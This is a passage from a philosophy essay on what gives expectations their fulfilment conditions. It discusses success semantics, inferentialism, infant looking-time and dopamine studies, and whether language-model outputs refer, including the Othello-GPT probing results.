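|---|---|---|---|
| To get to York | The train goes on to York | Waits at noon with his luggage | The train arrives at noon and goes on to York |
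| To meet his friend | She is on the train | Waits at the barrier at noon | The train arrives at noon with her on it |
| To win some money | The loser will pay up | Bets that the train will arrive at noon | The train arrives at noon and the loser pays |

The only condition common to these successes is that the train arrives at noon, so that is the content of the belief they share. His belief that his friend is on the train is separate and would combine with a different range of desires.

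One problem is that true beliefs do not guarantee success. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, gives the example of someone who rightly believes that he poured water into his flask, but does not know that it has a hole. All his beliefs may be true, and he still goes thirsty. Whyte replied that anyone who acts must also believe that nothing will get in the way, so this man had a false belief. But people often act without being sure that they will succeed. Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel argued that an agent implicitly knows that there are no obstacles, in the sense that his success would justify him in believing it. González de Prado Salas points out that this does not help with failed actions, which are the cases that cause the problem.

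Shojaeenejad prefers Bence Nanay's idea that a belief's truth only makes success more likely. This avoids the problem of obstacles but seems to count too many conditions as part of a belief's content. If the train leaves Leeds on time, the man's plans are more likely to succeed, but his expectation is that it will arrive at noon.

Many expectations also fall short of full belief. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief (2014)* describes Ida, who gives some claim a probability of one half. She may well accept a free bet that pays $500 if the claim is false, and then her action will succeed only if what she half expects does not happen. A defender could reply that the content of her belief is whatever would guarantee her success if she were certain. But the defender then has to explain, without mentioning their content, what makes her present state and that certainty two degrees of the same belief.

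The most serious problem is circularity. To work out what the man on the platform believes, we had to know what he wants. Whyte similarly explained the content of most desires as what the resulting actions would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true. So to work out what the man wants, we have to know what he believes. Definitions that depend on each other can still be informative if only one interpretation fits them both. Shojaeenejad argues that these two specify too little about truth and fulfilment to rule out all but one interpretation.

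The bet shows why. Suppose the man wins if the train arrives at noon and loses otherwise. We would naturally say that he wants to win and expects the train at noon. But we could also say that he wants to lose and expects the train not to arrive at noon. His bet would fulfil that desire if that belief were true, so this interpretation fits both definitions equally well. We can reverse his other beliefs and desires too, wherever an action succeeds if and only if the beliefs behind it are true, much like swapping the bang and the silence.

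### Does reinforcement answer Wittgenstein?

In 1991 Whyte tried to break the circle by finding some basic desires whose content does not depend on any beliefs. He returned to Russell's idea that getting what one wants makes the desire go away, but added that it must also reinforce the behaviour that led to it, making the person more likely to behave that way when he next has the desire. This answers the objection about the punch, since losing his appetite to a punch does not make a man more likely to seek one the next time he wants an apple. The theory requires only that an outcome would reinforce the behaviour, not that it has ever done so. Even Swampman can therefore want something as soon as he appears.

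Like Baumann's repair of Russell, this does not separate satisfaction from fulfilment, as Whyte himself saw. Suppose a woman wants to eat real cherries but cannot tell them from imitations. Eating imitation cherries would make her desire go away and make her more likely to buy from the same seller, though she would not have got what she wanted. Conversely, if she were paralysed and someone forced real cherries down her throat, she would have eaten cherries, but there would be no behaviour of hers to reinforce.

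Whyte added that an outcome counts only if it would still reinforce the behaviour however much the person's perception improved. With a sharper sense of taste, the woman would reject the imitations. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we cannot decide what counts as an improvement without assuming something about what the person wants. We could instead count any new ability to tell things apart, but Shojaeenejad replies that detecting microscopic events has nothing to do with wanting cherries, and that sharper senses might change what the woman wants. Sharper senses would also make no difference when she is paralysed.

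The pear is an even harder case for Whyte's definition than the imitation cherries. A man who looks for an apple and happily eats a pear can see that it is a pear, and he may well go back for another the next time he wants an apple. Better eyesight would not change this, so the definition still implies that the pear fulfilled his desire for an apple.

Shojaeenejad suggests starting with simpler desires for experiences, such as a cherry-like taste. Imitation cherries provide that taste, so they fulfil the desire. We can then explain the simplest beliefs by how they help to fulfil these desires, use those beliefs to explain more complex desires, and so on. This probably gives the theory a non-circular starting point, but it does so by choosing desires for which satisfaction and fulfilment coincide. Wittgenstein's objection was about desires for which they do not. When the theory moves on to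 more complex desires, it has to explain how wanting an apple comes to differ from wanting anything that tastes nice.

Success semantics also has trouble with Nell's expectation. If she is thirsty, XYZ will quench her thirst as well as H2O would, so opening the tap succeeds with either liquid. Unless something already makes her desire a desire for H2O in particular, it implies that XYZ would fulfil her expectation, which Putnam denied.

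### Role and reference together

Block's two-factor theory of 1986 combines inferential role with reference. Nell and her twin hold out their cups for the same reason, and an empty barrel would surprise them both. Block explained what they share by the role their states play in their thinking, counting only what goes on inside them. Philosophers call this shared factor narrow content. But which liquid would fulfil each expectation also depends on the twins' surroundings, so Block thought a separate theory of reference was needed. Shojaeenejad recommends success semantics for this purpose, despite its difficulty with Nell.

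Two expectations can also differ in role but not in reference. Scientists had to discover that water is H2O, and a pupil who has not yet learned this may expect water from the tap without expecting H2O. The same liquid would fulfil either expectation, but the pupil would draw different conclusions from each. If we described the expectations only by the liquid that would fulfil them, we would miss this difference in role.

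But if role and reference are independent, it is unclear what keeps them aligned. Fodor and Lepore asked what would prevent a sentence from having the inferential role of one claim and the truth condition of an unrelated one. An expectation could then make a man cover his ears, infer that there will be a noise and rule out silence, even though only silence would fulfil it. Such an expectation is hard to make sense of, and a two-factor theorist has to explain why people do not have expectations like this.

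Block's partial answer was that a word's role determines which kind of relation fixes its reference. For example, a name's history matters because speakers use it as a name and defer to earlier speakers about whom or what it stands for. This explains why a particular theory of reference applies to names, but it does not guarantee that the reference that theory assigns will fit the rest of the name's role.

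Success semantics can do better, because it derives the fulfilment condition from what the state leads people to do. If the man wants to protect his hearing, covering his ears is useful only if there is a bang, so silence cannot fulfil his expectation. Teleosemantics can offer a similar explanation based on what was useful to his ancestors. Both theories keep role and reference aligned by making reference depend on part of the role, so the two factors are no longer independent.

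However, an expectation's fulfilment condition should not have to fit every inference a person makes. After ten reds in a row at roulette, a gambler may infer that black will come up next. This inference is part of how he thinks, but it is a bad one, and his expectation has the same fulfilment condition as anyone else's expectation of black. If that condition had to fit all his inferences, he could never be wrong about roulette.

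## Expectations in animals and infants

When a dog hears its owner's car, it runs to the front door and waits, but it has made no claim that anyone could hold it to. If the content of an expectation comes only from linguistic practice, the dog does not expect its owner in the sense that a person waiting in the hall might, and a five-month-old baby expects nothing in that sense.

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein allows that a dog can believe its master is at the door, but asks whether it could also believe that he will come the day after tomorrow. The problem seems to be that nothing the dog could do today would count as expecting him on Thursday rather than Friday, whereas a person can say "Thursday" or mark it on a calendar. On this reading, an animal can have only the expectations that its behaviour could show.

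Brandom distinguishes more sharply between responding to something and classifying it. He points out that iron responds reliably to moisture by rusting, but nobody thinks it classifies its surroundings as wet. He sees a parrot that squawks at red things as a more complicated case of the same kind, because the parrot cannot use its response as a reason for anything. A dog is awake and can feel things, but on his view it has beliefs only in a sense derived from the beliefs of speakers.

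### Davidson on surprise

Donald Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), tried to show that a creature without language has no beliefs, which would mean that it has no expectations. He imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and being surprised to find none. He could be startled without having believed anything, but surprise, he argues, requires him to notice a contrast between what he believed and what he now finds. To notice this is to believe that his earlier belief was false, so he needs the concept of belief, and with it the idea that things are a certain way whatever anyone thinks.

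Davidson also held that nobody could have beliefs without being open to surprises of this kind. He thought people get the idea of objective truth by communicating with one another about the same things, which takes language. He admitted he did not know how to prove this last step, though he could not see how else a creature might get the idea.

Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, replies that "concept of belief" can mean several things. She argues that on each meaning, evidence from infants and animals makes some premise false, and that the premises are all true only if the meaning shifts between them, in which case the conclusion does not follow. For example, thinking "I believed there was a coin, and I was wrong" may well require words, but it is doubtful that believing there is a coin requires being able to think this. A man who finds his pocket empty may start searching the floor,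 having changed his mind about where the coin is without thinking about his beliefs.

### Dolls behind a screen

Psychologists have tested infants for something like surprise by measuring how long they look at things. Karen Wynn (1992), in *Addition and subtraction by human infants*, showed 32 five-month-olds a small stage. Half saw one doll. A screen came up and hid it, and a hand placed a second doll behind the screen. The other half saw two dolls, then the screen, and then a hand taking one doll away. When the screen dropped, it revealed one doll or two, because the experimenter could add or remove a doll through a hidden trapdoor. Each infant saw six of these trials, and the right and wrong results alternated.

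| What the infants saw | Average look at one doll | Average look at two dolls |
|---|---|---|
| One doll, then another added | 13.4 seconds | 12.8 seconds |
| Two dolls, then one removed | 10.5 seconds | 13.7 seconds |

Both groups looked longer at the wrong number, but the addition group did so by only about half a second. In another experiment, 16 infants saw one doll added to another and then either two dolls or three. They looked at three for 11.9 seconds and at two for 10.0. Wynn concluded that infants can calculate the exact results of simple sums, and that people are probably born with this ability.

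Her results only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, which Replication Index's *Baby Einstein* (2019) treats as a warning that they might not replicate. They have replicated fairly well. In *Babies and Math*, Christodoulou, Lac and Moore (2017) combined 12 studies with 550 infants and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. They thought that some failed studies had probably gone unpublished, but that the effect would survive correction for this. They also stressed that such an analysis cannot show why infants look longer at the wrong number.

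In Wynn's main experiment, the wrong number of dolls is also the number the infant saw at the start, one before the addition and two before the subtraction. Infants sometimes prefer to look at what is familiar, and Cohen and Marks (2002) suggested that this preference, together with a liking for larger numbers of things, could instead explain Wynn's results. Carey (2002), in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants*, answered that they had made their explanation plausible but were far from showing that it fitted the existing data. Later experiments gave infants more time to get used to the dolls beforehand, with mixed results. In Moore and Cocas's *Perception Precedes Computation* (2006), for instance, the boys did not behave as Wynn would have predicted.

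Bremner, Slater and colleagues (2017) found better evidence in *Young infants' visual fixation patterns in addition and subtraction tasks* by recording where infants looked. They repeated Wynn's procedure with 34 infants, 31 of whom looked longer at the wrong number. When two toys wrongly remained after a subtraction, 15 of 17 infants looked longer at the toy that the hand had taken away. After an addition, when two toys was the correct result, only 10 of 17 looked longer at the toy in that position. A preference for the familiar pair would not explain why infants looked longer at the toy that should have gone.

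Bremner and colleagues infer that the infants were keeping track of each toy separately and had no symbol for the number of toys. This goes a little beyond their data, since someone who expected exactly one toy might also stare at an extra one. But *What representations might underlie infant numerical knowledge* (Uller, Carey and colleagues, 1999) provides some support. Infants in that study looked longer at the wrong result of an addition if the first object was on the stage before the screen went up, but not if both objects were put behind a screen that was already there. They should have been able to count the objects either way, but an object is probably easier to keep track of if they have seen it in place before it is hidden.

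In any looking-time study, infants might look longer at an impossible event only because it looks new. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. These studies were about objects and people's actions, not arithmetic. In a typical one, infants watch a ball roll along a platform until they lose interest. They then see it roll along a new platform, which is possible, or roll off the end of a platform and hang in the air, which is impossible. On average, infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at the new but possible event than at the last familiar one, and 2.1 seconds longer at the impossible event than at the possible one. Infants who had lost interest faster in the familiar event looked longer at the visually new one, but showed no greater interest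 in the impossible one. If impossible events attracted attention only by looking new, these infants should have shown greater interest in them too.

More recent results are less consistent. In *Amazed or Amused* (2026), 88 six-month-olds watched impossible and ordinary events at home. They looked at the impossible events more often, though not for longer, and were more likely to reach towards them. *ManyBabies 3* found no sign in the looking times of 839 infants that they had learned an abstract rule, although its task differed from Wynn's. Looking time is a noisy measure. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) put more weight on what infants do next, because infants are more likely to explore and learn about things that have just behaved impossibly.

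### A drop of juice that fails to come

Recordings from single brain cells show a mismatch more directly. Wolfram Schultz's group recorded from dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrains of macaques. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague interpreted the results using a theory of learning. When a monkey received juice without warning, the neurons fired more. After a light had repeatedly come on before the juice, they responded to the light instead of the juice. If the light came on and no juice followed, their firing dropped below its normal rate at about the time the juice was due.

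The theory says that the neurons signal a prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives, R, and the reward it predicted, V:

*error = R − V*

*new V = old V + α × error*

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose that it is 0.5, a drop of juice is worth 1, and the monkey at first predicts nothing:

| Trial | Predicted | Received | Error | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
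| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

This explains why the response to the juice fades and why firing dips when the juice is missing. Explaining why the neurons come to fire at the light requires comparing predictions from moment to moment. The error is the reward received now, plus the reward still predicted, minus the reward predicted a moment ago. For a fully trained monkey, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives, no further reward is predicted, so the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

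Dopamine neurons also respond to a change in timing. According to the review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, when a reward comes late, their activity dips at the usual time and rises in a burst when the reward arrives. Nothing happens to the monkey at the usual time, so the dip must depend on a state that the light produced earlier.

Later work has complicated this account. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* describes dopamine neurons in rats that fire more, rather than less, when a reward is missing, and whose activity seems to help the rat change what it is doing. Researchers also disagree about how animals learn the predictions. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* describes a newer model, in which an animal that gets a reward looks back for cues that came before it. The animal can then work out how often the reward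 follows the cue. If the cue preceded 90% of rewards but occurs twice as often as rewards do, a reward follows it 45% of the time. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that animals learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, as this model implies. Qian and colleagues have evidence against the model, but *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* disputes their interpretation. On both the older and newer models, the animal ends up with a state that concerns what will follow the cue.

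### Being wrong without being answerable

The prediction-error formula is a problem for Davidson because it compares a prediction with an outcome without representing the fact that the animal made a prediction. So an animal could register that things had not gone as predicted, and adjust, without having a belief about a belief. The absence of juice is hardly startling in itself, and Bremner's infants responded differently to the same two toys depending on what the hand had done, so it would be hard for Davidson to say that these are merely startle responses. He could reserve the word "surprise" for cases in which someone reflects on an earlier belief, but then he would need another argument that all believers must be capable of surprise in this sense.

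Responding to a mismatch is not enough for belief, however. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set value and responds to the difference, but few people would say it expects 20 degrees. Brandom would presumably group the monkey's neurons with the thermostat and the rusting iron.

Experiments on rats make it harder to maintain that an expectation's role in language fixes its content. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* describes an experiment in which rats first learned that one cue was followed by a second, with no reward. They then learned that the second cue was followed by a reward. When the first cue came on again, their dopamine neurons fired strongly, although no reward had ever followed it. The rats had apparently inferred the reward by combining two things they had learned separately.

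Brandom can reply that this is not inference in his sense, because nobody holds the rat to its conclusion and the rat cannot give a reason for it. He is right that only speakers hold one another to account in this way. But a rat can be wrong about whether food is coming even if nobody holds it to account, and it changes its prediction when the food does not arrive. Its state therefore has a fulfilment condition of some kind, which a referential account such as teleosemantics can try to explain by the state's function. An inferentialist who denies that the state has such a condition has to say that the rat's mistake exists only in our description of it.

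### The oldest tree in sight

It is much harder to say exactly what such a state represents. Davidson discusses a case from the philosopher Norman Malcolm in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. It seems to think the cat is up there. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think the cat went up the oldest tree? With a person we could ask, or see which other claims she accepted, but for the dog there may be no answer.

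Using Brandom's distinction between "that" and "of", we can say of the oak that the dog expects the cat to come down from it. We can thereby specify where the cat would have to appear, and so at least roughly which events would fulfil the expectation, without specifying how the dog thinks of the tree or implying that it thinks of it as an oak.

The same uncertainty affects the infant studies. A baby who stares at the second toy might have expected one toy, or that this toy would be gone, or a smaller amount of toy. Wynn considered the last possibility and thought it less likely. An adult could distinguish these expectations in a sentence. *The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic* warns that using the word "arithmetic" for what infants do can lead people to misread the data. Wynn's conclusion is an example, since keeping track of two toys does not require the thought that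 one and one make two.

Experiments can narrow down what an animal expects. In the formula, V is only an amount of reward, so a monkey that was due apple juice and got equally good pear juice would show no error. But in 2017 Takahashi and colleagues swapped chocolate-flavoured milk for vanilla, which their rats liked equally well, and some dopamine neurons responded to the change. So the rats expected a particular flavour as well as something good.

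Experiments can partly address even Wittgenstein's question about the future. In 2007 Raby and colleagues taught scrub-jays that they would get breakfast after a night in one compartment but not after a night in another. When the birds unexpectedly had a chance to store food in the evening, they put more in the compartment without breakfast. This behaviour looks suited to the next morning. To expect no breakfast on Thursday without expecting the same on Friday, a jay would also need a way to treat the two mornings differently in advance, which is easy for anyone who has names for the days.

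## Whether a language model's sentences have fulfilment conditions

A language model trained only on text has names for all the days but has never lived through one, which puts it in roughly the opposite position to the scrub-jay. Suppose a programmer shows a model some code, and it writes "The test will fail". She runs the test, and it fails. The failure fulfilled the sentence as she read it, but perhaps the sentence had that fulfilment condition only because she read it that way, as someone might find a forecast in tea leaves.

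Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a model's output is more like a trail left by ants or a text message written by a person. In their example, ants at a picnic happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words to a friend. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, while the ants have said nothing.

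Even if the model's output is like Luke's text, the model may not expect anything. A fortune cookie can contain the words "You will travel soon", which are true if the person who opens it travels soon, though the machine that folded the cookie had no expectations. So a sentence can have a fulfilment condition even if the model that produced it has no state with that condition. Millière and Buckner think people often disagree about whether the sentence has such a condition, and whether the model has such a state, because they already hold different theories of what gives words their meaning. They think these theories also affect which evidence people count as relevant.

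### Learning from text alone

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each word leads only to more words, so the learner never finds out what any of them stand for. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models face a version of the same problem, although they compute with vectors (lists of numbers) rather than symbols.

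Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case against language models in 2020. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains, they defined form as anything observable in language, such as marks or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They concluded that a system trained only on form could not learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people on land. It might use "coconut" flawlessly in conversation but could not pick out a coconut. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the respondents to a 2022 survey of researchers in the field thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

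The octopus can't pick out the things that words refer to, but people can lack the same ability and still refer. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish Bender and Koller's question, whether a model could learn the relation between words and things, from the question of whether the model's words refer to things, regardless of what it has learned.

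### Stamps, colours and the meaning of "fail"

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online. People can recognise all of these as stamps, without having considered every possible stamp, because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. If such relations give a word its meaning, a model that has learned them has learned much of the meaning. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, so the octopus knows some of the role of "coconut" but not the part about what coconuts look like.

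They also explain how text could teach a model these relations. Gravity shapes the moon's path, so astronomers can work back from the path to a theory of gravity. Human concepts similarly shape what people write, so a model could work back from text to the relations between those concepts. In one study they cite, a model trained on text had learned important parts of how colours relate to one another. In another, models needed only a few examples linking words to real colours or directions to link the other colour and direction words correctly.

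This is good evidence that models learn relations between concepts, but the second study also shows the limits of those relations, since the models still needed the examples. The swap of bang and silence raised the same problem. A model might learn that "The test will fail" excludes "The test will pass" and often leads to "There is a bug", but that alone would not settle which of the two outcomes "fail" stands for. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they allow reference some part in meaning. But then the relations they emphasise do not fix the fulfilment condition by themselves.

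Millière and Buckner raise two further doubts. Block's version of the theory required a concept's role to connect perception with action, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. It is also unclear whether the statistical associations that a model learns amount to inferences. For example, "pass" and "fail" occur in very similar contexts, but a model could learn this without learning that they exclude each other.

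The first doubt is weaker when developers connect the model to tools. If the model can run the test, a failing test causes an error message, and the model responds by writing "The test failed" and changing the code. These steps look much like Sellars's entry and departure transitions. The error message is also text, but the failure caused it, and this causal link helps to settle that "fail" stands for failing.

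### Human feedback as a source of norms

Arai and Tsugawa (2024) apply Brandom's theory directly to language models in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*. They think purely linguistic models do not represent the world at all. If developers replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-coloured", the model would probably say that apples are rainbow-coloured. Arai and Tsugawa therefore propose that truth, for a chatbot, is established between it and its users. Human feedback provides the norms, because people who rate an answer badly are in effect sanctioning the model for it.

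To use people's rankings, developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they minimise this quantity:

*loss = −ln σ(r of the preferred answer − r of the other answer)*

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.69 when both answers get the same score, 0.13 when the preferred answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, while penalising it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

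Nothing in the formula refers to the test. If raters preferred "The test will pass" because it sounded competent, that answer would get the higher score even if the test then failed. On a consensus theory, the answer would also seem to be true. That is surely wrong, because a test can fail when everyone agrees that it will pass. Brandom's own theory can avoid this result, as the fast station clock example showed, so Arai and Tsugawa have adopted a weaker view than they needed to.

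Arai and Tsugawa also set aside the difference between hyper-inferentialism, which they think suits text-only models, and strong inferentialism, which could suit models that take in images. This difference is crucial for fulfilment conditions, because only strong inferentialism has observation reports to rule out the swap. They do admit the difficulty that Brandom's theory is about separate propositions while a model processes continuous vectors, and they leave open whether models use concepts in the sense Brandom requires.

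### Can a model undertake a commitment?

Other inferentialists use Brandom's theory to reach the opposite conclusion. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that when a person talks to a model, only the person keeps score. Only people decide whether an output is correct, only they are accountable for acting on it, and the output has no standing until somebody takes it up. Fenoglio holds that this remains true however capable the model becomes, although better models make it easier to forget.

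On this view, "The test will fail" can still be wrong, but the mistake is not the model's. The programmer judges the sentence by the standards of her own language, so she and other speakers give it its fulfilment condition. This position is coherent and explains why nobody would blame the model as they would blame a colleague who had promised to check the code.

However, Fenoglio's theory gives an odd result when nobody is reading. Suppose a model working alone writes "The leap-year test will fail" in its notes, rewrites the part of the code that handles leap years, and deletes the notes. By Fenoglio's third condition, the sentence never had any standing. Yet it seems to have been about the leap-year test, and this helps explain why the model rewrote that part of the code. Fenoglio could reply that causing something is not the same as undertaking a commitment. That is true, but then a sentence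 can be about a test without anyone taking it up, and the theory does not explain how.

Fenoglio also argues that no behaviour could show that a model undertakes commitments, because undertaking them depends on its position in a practice and not on its abilities. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. A company can owe money, although it has no mind, because courts and customers hold it to its contracts. If people came to hold models to what they say in a similar way, Fenoglio's argument would no longer rule out that models undertake commitments.

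Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, relies more on how models work. Following a rule, unlike merely conforming to it, requires a speaker to be open to challenge and correction. Sambrotta thinks training, even with human feedback, gives a model only statistical patterns of words, so the model conforms to the rules of inference without following them. He describes its outputs as simulated assertions and calls them "degenerate speech acts".

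Sambrotta considers three other descriptions. The first is that a model asserts things on someone else's behalf, as a spokesman does, but usually nobody has taken responsibility for its output. The second is that it is like a small child who can only partly assert things, but he denies that it has even a partial grasp of inferential norms. He is more sympathetic to the third, that users make believe that a responsible speaker produced the output.

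Sambrotta gives too little attention to the comparison with the child. Sellars's child also conforms to rules before she understands them. Commitments would appear in neither a description of a child's neurons nor a description of a model's statistics. If commitments depend on how speakers treat one another, as Brandom thinks, a speaker's internal mechanism cannot determine whether the speaker has any. Sambrotta's better argument is that people do not hold models answerable in the way they gradually come to hold children answerable.

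Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* also turns from reference to commitment, because a model can refer successfully and still produce false or unstable claims. A false sentence still has a fulfilment condition, since it could not be false without one. Instability, however, makes it difficult to attribute a commitment or an expectation to the model. If it writes "The test will fail" on one run and "The test will pass" on the next, each sentence has a clear fulfilment condition, but it is hard to say which outcome the model expects.

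### Borrowed words

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words may refer for the same reason a person's do. Suppose all Luke knows about Peano comes from one false sentence he read. He still refers to Peano when he uses the name, because he belongs to a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same sentence has also received a name with that history. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the main question is whether the model belongs to the community, which they do not claim to have settled.

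Membership in a linguistic community may require at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does. Children seem to have such intentions even though they couldn't explain them. To show that isolation is no obstacle, Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages like "Get me out of here!", and it is natural to think that his words refer. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so it is easy to credit him with intentions. The example shows that a speaker doesn't need to see or touch what his words stand for, but not that a model has whatever else allows Izzy's words to refer.

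Two philosophers whom Millière and Buckner discuss argue that the intention is unnecessary. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace it, because developers build the model to keep using words as they are used in the training text. Jessica Pepp argues that mechanically repeating a word is enough to pass on its reference, even for people.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that Koch has misunderstood the training. The model uses texts only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. The essay still concludes that a model's outputs can be true or false, because its designers intended it to give true and relevant answers. Similarly, a thermostat can display the temperature correctly without intending anything, because its makers designed it to do so.

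The comparison with counting seems too strong. A count of "and" would be much the same whatever the books were about, but a model's training depends on patterns that exist because people were writing about particular things. The essay also relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works. The thermostat is a better argument. Its designers didn't have her living room in mind, just as no designer had this programmer's test in mind.

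None of these accounts fully explains what would fulfil "The test will fail". The history of the word "test" connects it with tests in general, but the programmer's question settles which test the sentence is about, because she had just shown the model one. The fulfilment condition therefore comes partly from the conversation.

Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) compare models to a technology for copying texts. A photocopy of a book is meaningful because the book was, although the photocopier intends nothing. But a model can draw a picture in typed characters and name its parts, or write a new test, call it "Bluebell" and predict that Bluebell will fail. In these cases, the model has no earlier use of the name to copy. According to Millière and Buckner, Lederman and Mahowald answer that if the best explanation of a model's behaviour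 attributes beliefs and intentions to it, then it has them, including the intention to name something. Pepp suggests a simpler ability to have a particular thing in mind, which need not involve beliefs. On either answer, the model does more than a photocopier to fix what its words stand for.

### The missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that any of this is enough. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", thinking that she has seen the animal. Her listeners can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assume that is what she means. What she said is still false, so her intention, not her listeners' interpretation, must have fixed the meaning of "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the point is general, because any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and only a speaker's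 intentions and beliefs can settle which one she is using.

They argue that models have no such intentions, even implicit ones. A model has one vector for "bat", whichever kind of bat the text is about, and the same type of network can process proteins or brain scans with nothing in it to indicate that these are not words. They conclude that the outputs have only "ersatz meaning". If a model answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the answer, and they take "bats" to mean the animals because the answer would otherwise be silly. Likewise, "The test will fail" would have a fulfilment condition only within the programmer's pretence that a competent speaker wrote it.

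They also reject Lederman and Mahowald's suggestion that models are really sensitive to meaning. If a community's language had the grammar of English but quite different meanings, and its texts showed exactly the same statistical patterns, a model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. This seems right, but it does not refute inherited reference. On Putnam's view, Nell and her twin also say the same sentences, though their words stand for different liquids.

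The claim about vectors is the weakest part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument. It is true of the vector the network starts with, but Millière and Buckner explain that each layer then adjusts a word's vector to suit the words around it. Arai and Tsugawa note that "bank" gets different vectors in texts about rivers and texts about money. So a model writing about flying mammals has a different internal state for "bat" from one writing about cricket. This does not prove that the state is about the animal. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, and a state that represented the animal and led the model to write "bat" would come close to meeting that description. Their argument therefore depends on whether a model's internal states represent anything, which researchers can investigate by experiment.

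### The board inside Othello-GPT

Millière and Buckner give two conditions that philosophers commonly impose on representations. The information condition requires a state to carry reliable information about some feature. The use condition requires that information to guide the system's behaviour, so that altering the state changes the behaviour in a way that makes sense. Othello-GPT is the clearest example of a network that appears to meet both conditions.

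Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Which moves are legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs on the board, and these can change many times. In a study published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, only on lists of moves. They never gave it a picture of the board or a statement of the rules.

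Researchers then trained a probe, a simple program that tries to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The probe could predict the state of the board, which meets the information condition. But a network can carry information that it never uses, so they also altered the internal activity to make one square appear to hold a disc of the other colour. Given the same list of moves, the network now predicted moves that would have been legal on the altered board, so it meets the use condition too.

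The two conditions still don't explain how such a state could be mistaken. To explain this, Millière and Buckner appeal to function, as teleosemantics does, with training in place of evolution. Training preserved these internal states because they helped the network predict moves, which they did by matching the board. A state that marks a black disc as white has therefore failed to do what training selected it for. They also describe a test for such errors, using grammar as their example. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether a probe reads the subject as plural, and whether correcting the internal state also corrects the verb.

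Later work suggests, however, that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than on one consistent method of working out the board. There is also no evidence that it plans by trying out future moves. This counts against saying that it understands the game as a whole, but its internal state for a single square could still be right or wrong.

A version of the swap also arises in Othello. Reflecting the board along the diagonal from a1 to h8 leaves the starting position the same and turns every legal game into another legal game, but it swaps c4 with d3. So the rules of the game cannot determine whether a given state of the network concerns c4 or d3. The state concerns c4 if it responds to the label "c4", because people use that label for that square and not the other. Even here, people's use of a sign helps to fix what the network's state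 is about.

### Training for accuracy

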